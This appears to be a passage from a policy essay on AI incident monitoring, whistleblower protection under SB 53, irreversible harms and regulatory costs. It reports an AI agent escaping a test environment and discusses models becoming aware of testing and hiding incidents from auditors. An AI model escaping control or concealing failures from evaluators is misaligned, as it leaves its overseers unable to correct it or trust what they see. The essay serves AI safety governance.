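Existing incident counts are a poor substitute for a system like Sentinel. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and reporting laws cover only serious cases. The counts are also not adjusted for how much people used AI. Recorded incidents rose by 143 per cent in two years, but if use tripled in that time, incidents relative to use fell by about a fifth.

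Many AI users do not keep the records that such a system would need. Fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy and misuse, according to a survey that Williams and Scurrell cite, and only 9 per cent of small firms do. The developer often holds the only full log of what a model did and which version was running.

Large cloud companies have better records, but they are less independent than health insurers. Google and Microsoft build advanced models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Cyber insurers might be more suitable, since they have their own reasons to investigate a loss before paying.

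Harms are also hard to trace to a model. A stolen database does not show whether a model wrote the attacker's code, or which one. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89 per cent annual rise in attacks by adversaries using AI, but the figure depends on analysts recognising AI's involvement and does not identify which developers' models were used.

Williams and Scurrell argue that a test before release cannot detect harms that may develop over months of use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill. They consider drug surveillance the closest precedent. They propose combining automated simulations, attempts by experts to provoke failures, and continuous monitoring after release. Outside evaluators would do this separately for different stages of life, because developers' tests usually assume a healthy adult user.

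Long-term monitoring would need a comparison group of people who do not use the product. In a 2025 survey that Williams and Scurrell cite, 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions. The other 28 per cent probably differ from them in many ways, so a simple comparison would be confounded, as the FDA's first query about dabigatran was. The developer might also replace the model before researchers had an answer.

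Records of ordinary use cannot reveal the risks of a model that only its developer uses. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If such a model escaped, a cloud company or a victim might notice, but only after the developer's own controls had failed. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators who work inside the company report incidents. Where a developer does not allow this, early warnings have to come from the developer or its staff.

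### Protection for staff who report dangers

SB 53 protects a narrower group of staff than American aviation law does. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

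An engineer who trains models and sees an alarming test result may fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer, but only for reporting a suspected breach of the law. This limit matters because an employee who had sent Boeing's simulator result to the FAA would have been reporting a danger rather than a violation. New York's general law is broader. It protects all employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a rule.

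SB 53 gives protected staff much the same advantage in court as aviation law does. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

AI staff can also have a great deal of money at stake. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI then dropped these terms. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop protected employees from making the reports it covers.

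Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Boeing also had a confidential reporting system, but its staff doubted that it was anonymous. If only eight people at an AI company saw a test result, their managers could probably guess who had reported it.

Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Each member of Boeing's ODA unit has a named contact at the FAA, whereas SB 53 sends state-level reports to the attorney general, a prosecutor who is now suing OpenAI. An employee with a modest concern may hesitate to go to a prosecutor first. A confidential programme like NASA's for pilots might be less daunting, but the source of an AI report would be harder to disguise because there are so few frontier developers.

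### Harm that allows no second attempt

Many of the older safeguards followed disasters, such as Vioxx, the 2008 financial crisis and the crash near Dulles. Society survived each one and could correct its rules. If an AI system escaped human control for good, or helped someone start a devastating pandemic, society might not be able to recover and correct its rules.

A clean record offers little reassurance about such harms, as with a bank's ruinous losses. If each new generation of models carried a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable disaster, 20 generations would still have an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of passing without one.

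Regulators can still learn before a catastrophe, as aviation regulators do from near misses, and the Hugging Face break-in was a warning of that kind. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce such evidence, since acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed.

This reply works only if small failures have the same causes as large ones and remain visible. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of being tested, and the main auditing methods to become less reliable. The number of known incidents might then fall because a more capable model hid them better, and regulators could mistake the decline for progress.

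Somebody also has to act on the warning. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS and still let the 737 MAX fly. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, but a company with less money or a closer rival might not have. That risk is the best argument for agreeing on limits in advance, even if perplexity turns out to be the wrong measure. A developer that reached the limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing, instead of deciding for itself how seriously to take a warning.

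### The cost of heavy rules

Strict rules could also do harm, partly by protecting large companies from competition. A $1 million audit costs 0.002 per cent of annual sales for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $10 million. American state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the main requirements. But as training becomes cheaper, smaller developers will be able to build dangerous models and will still be exempt.

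A cap on capability would hold back the leaders while others caught up, so it would help smaller rivals unless the leaders wrote the conditions for exceeding the cap to suit themselves. It would do little good if a major developer refused to join, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to restrict their products.

Delay also harms people. A stricter standard for drugs leads companies to abandon some good ones, and slower AI development would postpone medical and scientific advances. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give such benefits as a reason to keep building smarter AI. However, some safeguards cause much more delay than others. Protecting an engineer who reports a danger delays very little, while a cap delays every use that needs a more capable model. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of danger before imposing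 a cap, but conclusive evidence of an irreversible harm would come too late.
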